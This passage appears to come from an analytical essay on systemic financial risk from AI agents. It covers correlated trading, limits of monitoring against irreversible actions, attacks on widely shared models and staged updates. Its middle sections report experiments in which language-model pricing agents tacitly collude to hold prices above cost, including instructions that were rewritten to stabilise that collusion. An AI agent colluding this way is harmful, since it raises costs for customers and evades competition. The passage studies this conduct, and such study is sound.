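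This part needs few assumptions, because it is true of anything that all the firms depend on, including house prices. Nagaraj and Lee's stronger conclusion is that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, and only prevention can. That follows from their assumption that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action, and that nothing done while the agents are running affects how often one occurs. If the rate of such disasters is h per period, the chance of avoiding them for T periods is

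e^(−hT),

and by assumption a monitor cannot change h. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that can publish a dangerous secret in an instant. It is wrong for a bank that holds every large payment for an hour, since a reviewer can cancel the payment in that time. Nagaraj and Lee might count the delay as prevention, because the bank has to build it in beforehand, and in that case the disagreement is mostly about words. They describe all their numbers as illustrative.

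Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, do estimate a size. In their model of a share market, AI multiplies losses in extreme events by

M = 1/(1 − r), with r = φρβ/λ′.

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly their predictions feed back into what they predict, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. The formula has the same form as the one for forced sales. Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.7, ρ at 0.6 and β at 0.28, and conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger.

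If β is zero, M is 1, and similar signals make prices more volatile without multiplying losses. The multiplication therefore depends entirely on feedback. Meng and Chen infer β from how slowly gaps between prices and underlying values close, and concede that they cannot identify its cause directly. They infer φ from how similar investors' holdings have become, but that similarity could have other causes, such as the growth of index funds. The claim that risk accelerates as AI spreads also requires λ′ to fall. A lower λ′ normally means that orders move the price less, so it isn't obvious why it should make a crash worse.

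The theory can also be tested. If AI users make the same mistakes in good times and bad, their returns should differ from one another about as much in a crisis as in a calm market. In American filings covering 10,957 investment managers from 2013 to 2024, the differences among AI users' returns were 1.08 times as large under stress as in calm markets, which was not a significant change. For other managers, they were 1.41 times as large. This fits the theory, but the data are quarterly and the period contains few crises. The range of 18 to 54 per cent is best read as an illustration of the effect the mechanism could have.

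Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how closely their actions are linked, and how much infrastructure they share. The paper includes a small study of how share prices react to news about AI agents, but Gong does not present it as a test of the whole theoretical model.

### How alike AI agents are

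In all these models, the similarity of AI agents is an assumed input. Experiments suggest that agents running on the same model may be less alike than that description implies. Anand and colleagues (2025) found that agents built on language models behaved less alike than traders that used a simpler learning method.

Research on prices gives more detail, because sellers have to coordinate in some way to keep prices high together. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. In theory, competition in these markets pushes prices down almost to cost. But two agents could keep prices high when each saw the full history of its rival's prices and set one new price each period. Other agents saw a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose probabilities for a range of prices.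 When these agents competed against each other, they moved towards the competitive price.

A company's choice of what an agent sees and how often it acts can therefore matter as much as its choice of model. Two firms with the same model may behave quite differently, so a regulator who only counted the firms using each model could overestimate how alike they are. But if one vendor sells the same set-up to every shop in a town, the shops may act alike even though their owners have never spoken to each other.

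In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two agents compete under the same general instructions, which another language model rewrote over three rounds to improve their results. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly. The rewritten instructions also worked in markets that the agents had not seen before. Each market had only two agents, so the experiment is a poor guide to industries with many sellers.

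Variety among agents seems to make such coordination harder. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion weakened when the agents differed. But in some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent set a high price and a differently designed rival priced just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

High prices are a steady cost to customers, which is a different problem from hidden tail risk. The pricing experiments are relevant here because they measure how readily similar agents settle on the same course of action. They are weaker evidence about how agents would behave in a crisis. Agents that choose different prices on an ordinary day might still all sell in response to the same alarming news, and a market with stable demand doesn't test for that.

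### Faster warnings and repairs

Speed also shortens the time it takes to notice a mistake. If an AI agent loses money ten times as fast and its owner's automatic checks stop it ten times as soon, the total loss is the same. A fault like Knight's becomes apparent within minutes, so it is easier to find and correct than a bad mortgage, which may not default for years.

Acting faster helps much less with losses that build up slowly. Danielsson notes that the weaknesses behind a financial crisis take years to develop, often where no supervisor is looking. An AI system can approve a 30-year loan in a second, but its owner still has to wait to learn whether the borrower will repay it. Faster action could therefore speed up a collapse without giving earlier warning of it.

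Nagaraj and Lee find that a widely shared model becomes a more attractive target for attackers if the cost of an attack does not rise with the number of firms. For example, an attack that costs $5 million and yields $10,000 from each firm would lose money against 100 firms with a common weakness but make a $5 million profit against 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee also expect firms to spend too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others. A developer that finds the weakness first can protect all 1,000 firms with one update, but Danielsson thinks the attacker still has the advantage, since an attacker needs only one weak point and a defender has to cover them all. An attacker can also wait for a panic, when the people who would normally respond are busy.

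A fast update can itself make many firms fail at once, as CrowdStrike's did. A developer with 1,000 customers can limit the harm by sending an update to ten of them first and waiting a day. If the update fails within that day, it harms ten firms instead of 1,000. This works only if the first ten firms use the new code during the trial. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the staged installation did not test how the code would handle real orders. Likewise, a fault that appears only in a recession will pass a one-day trial and reach every firm.
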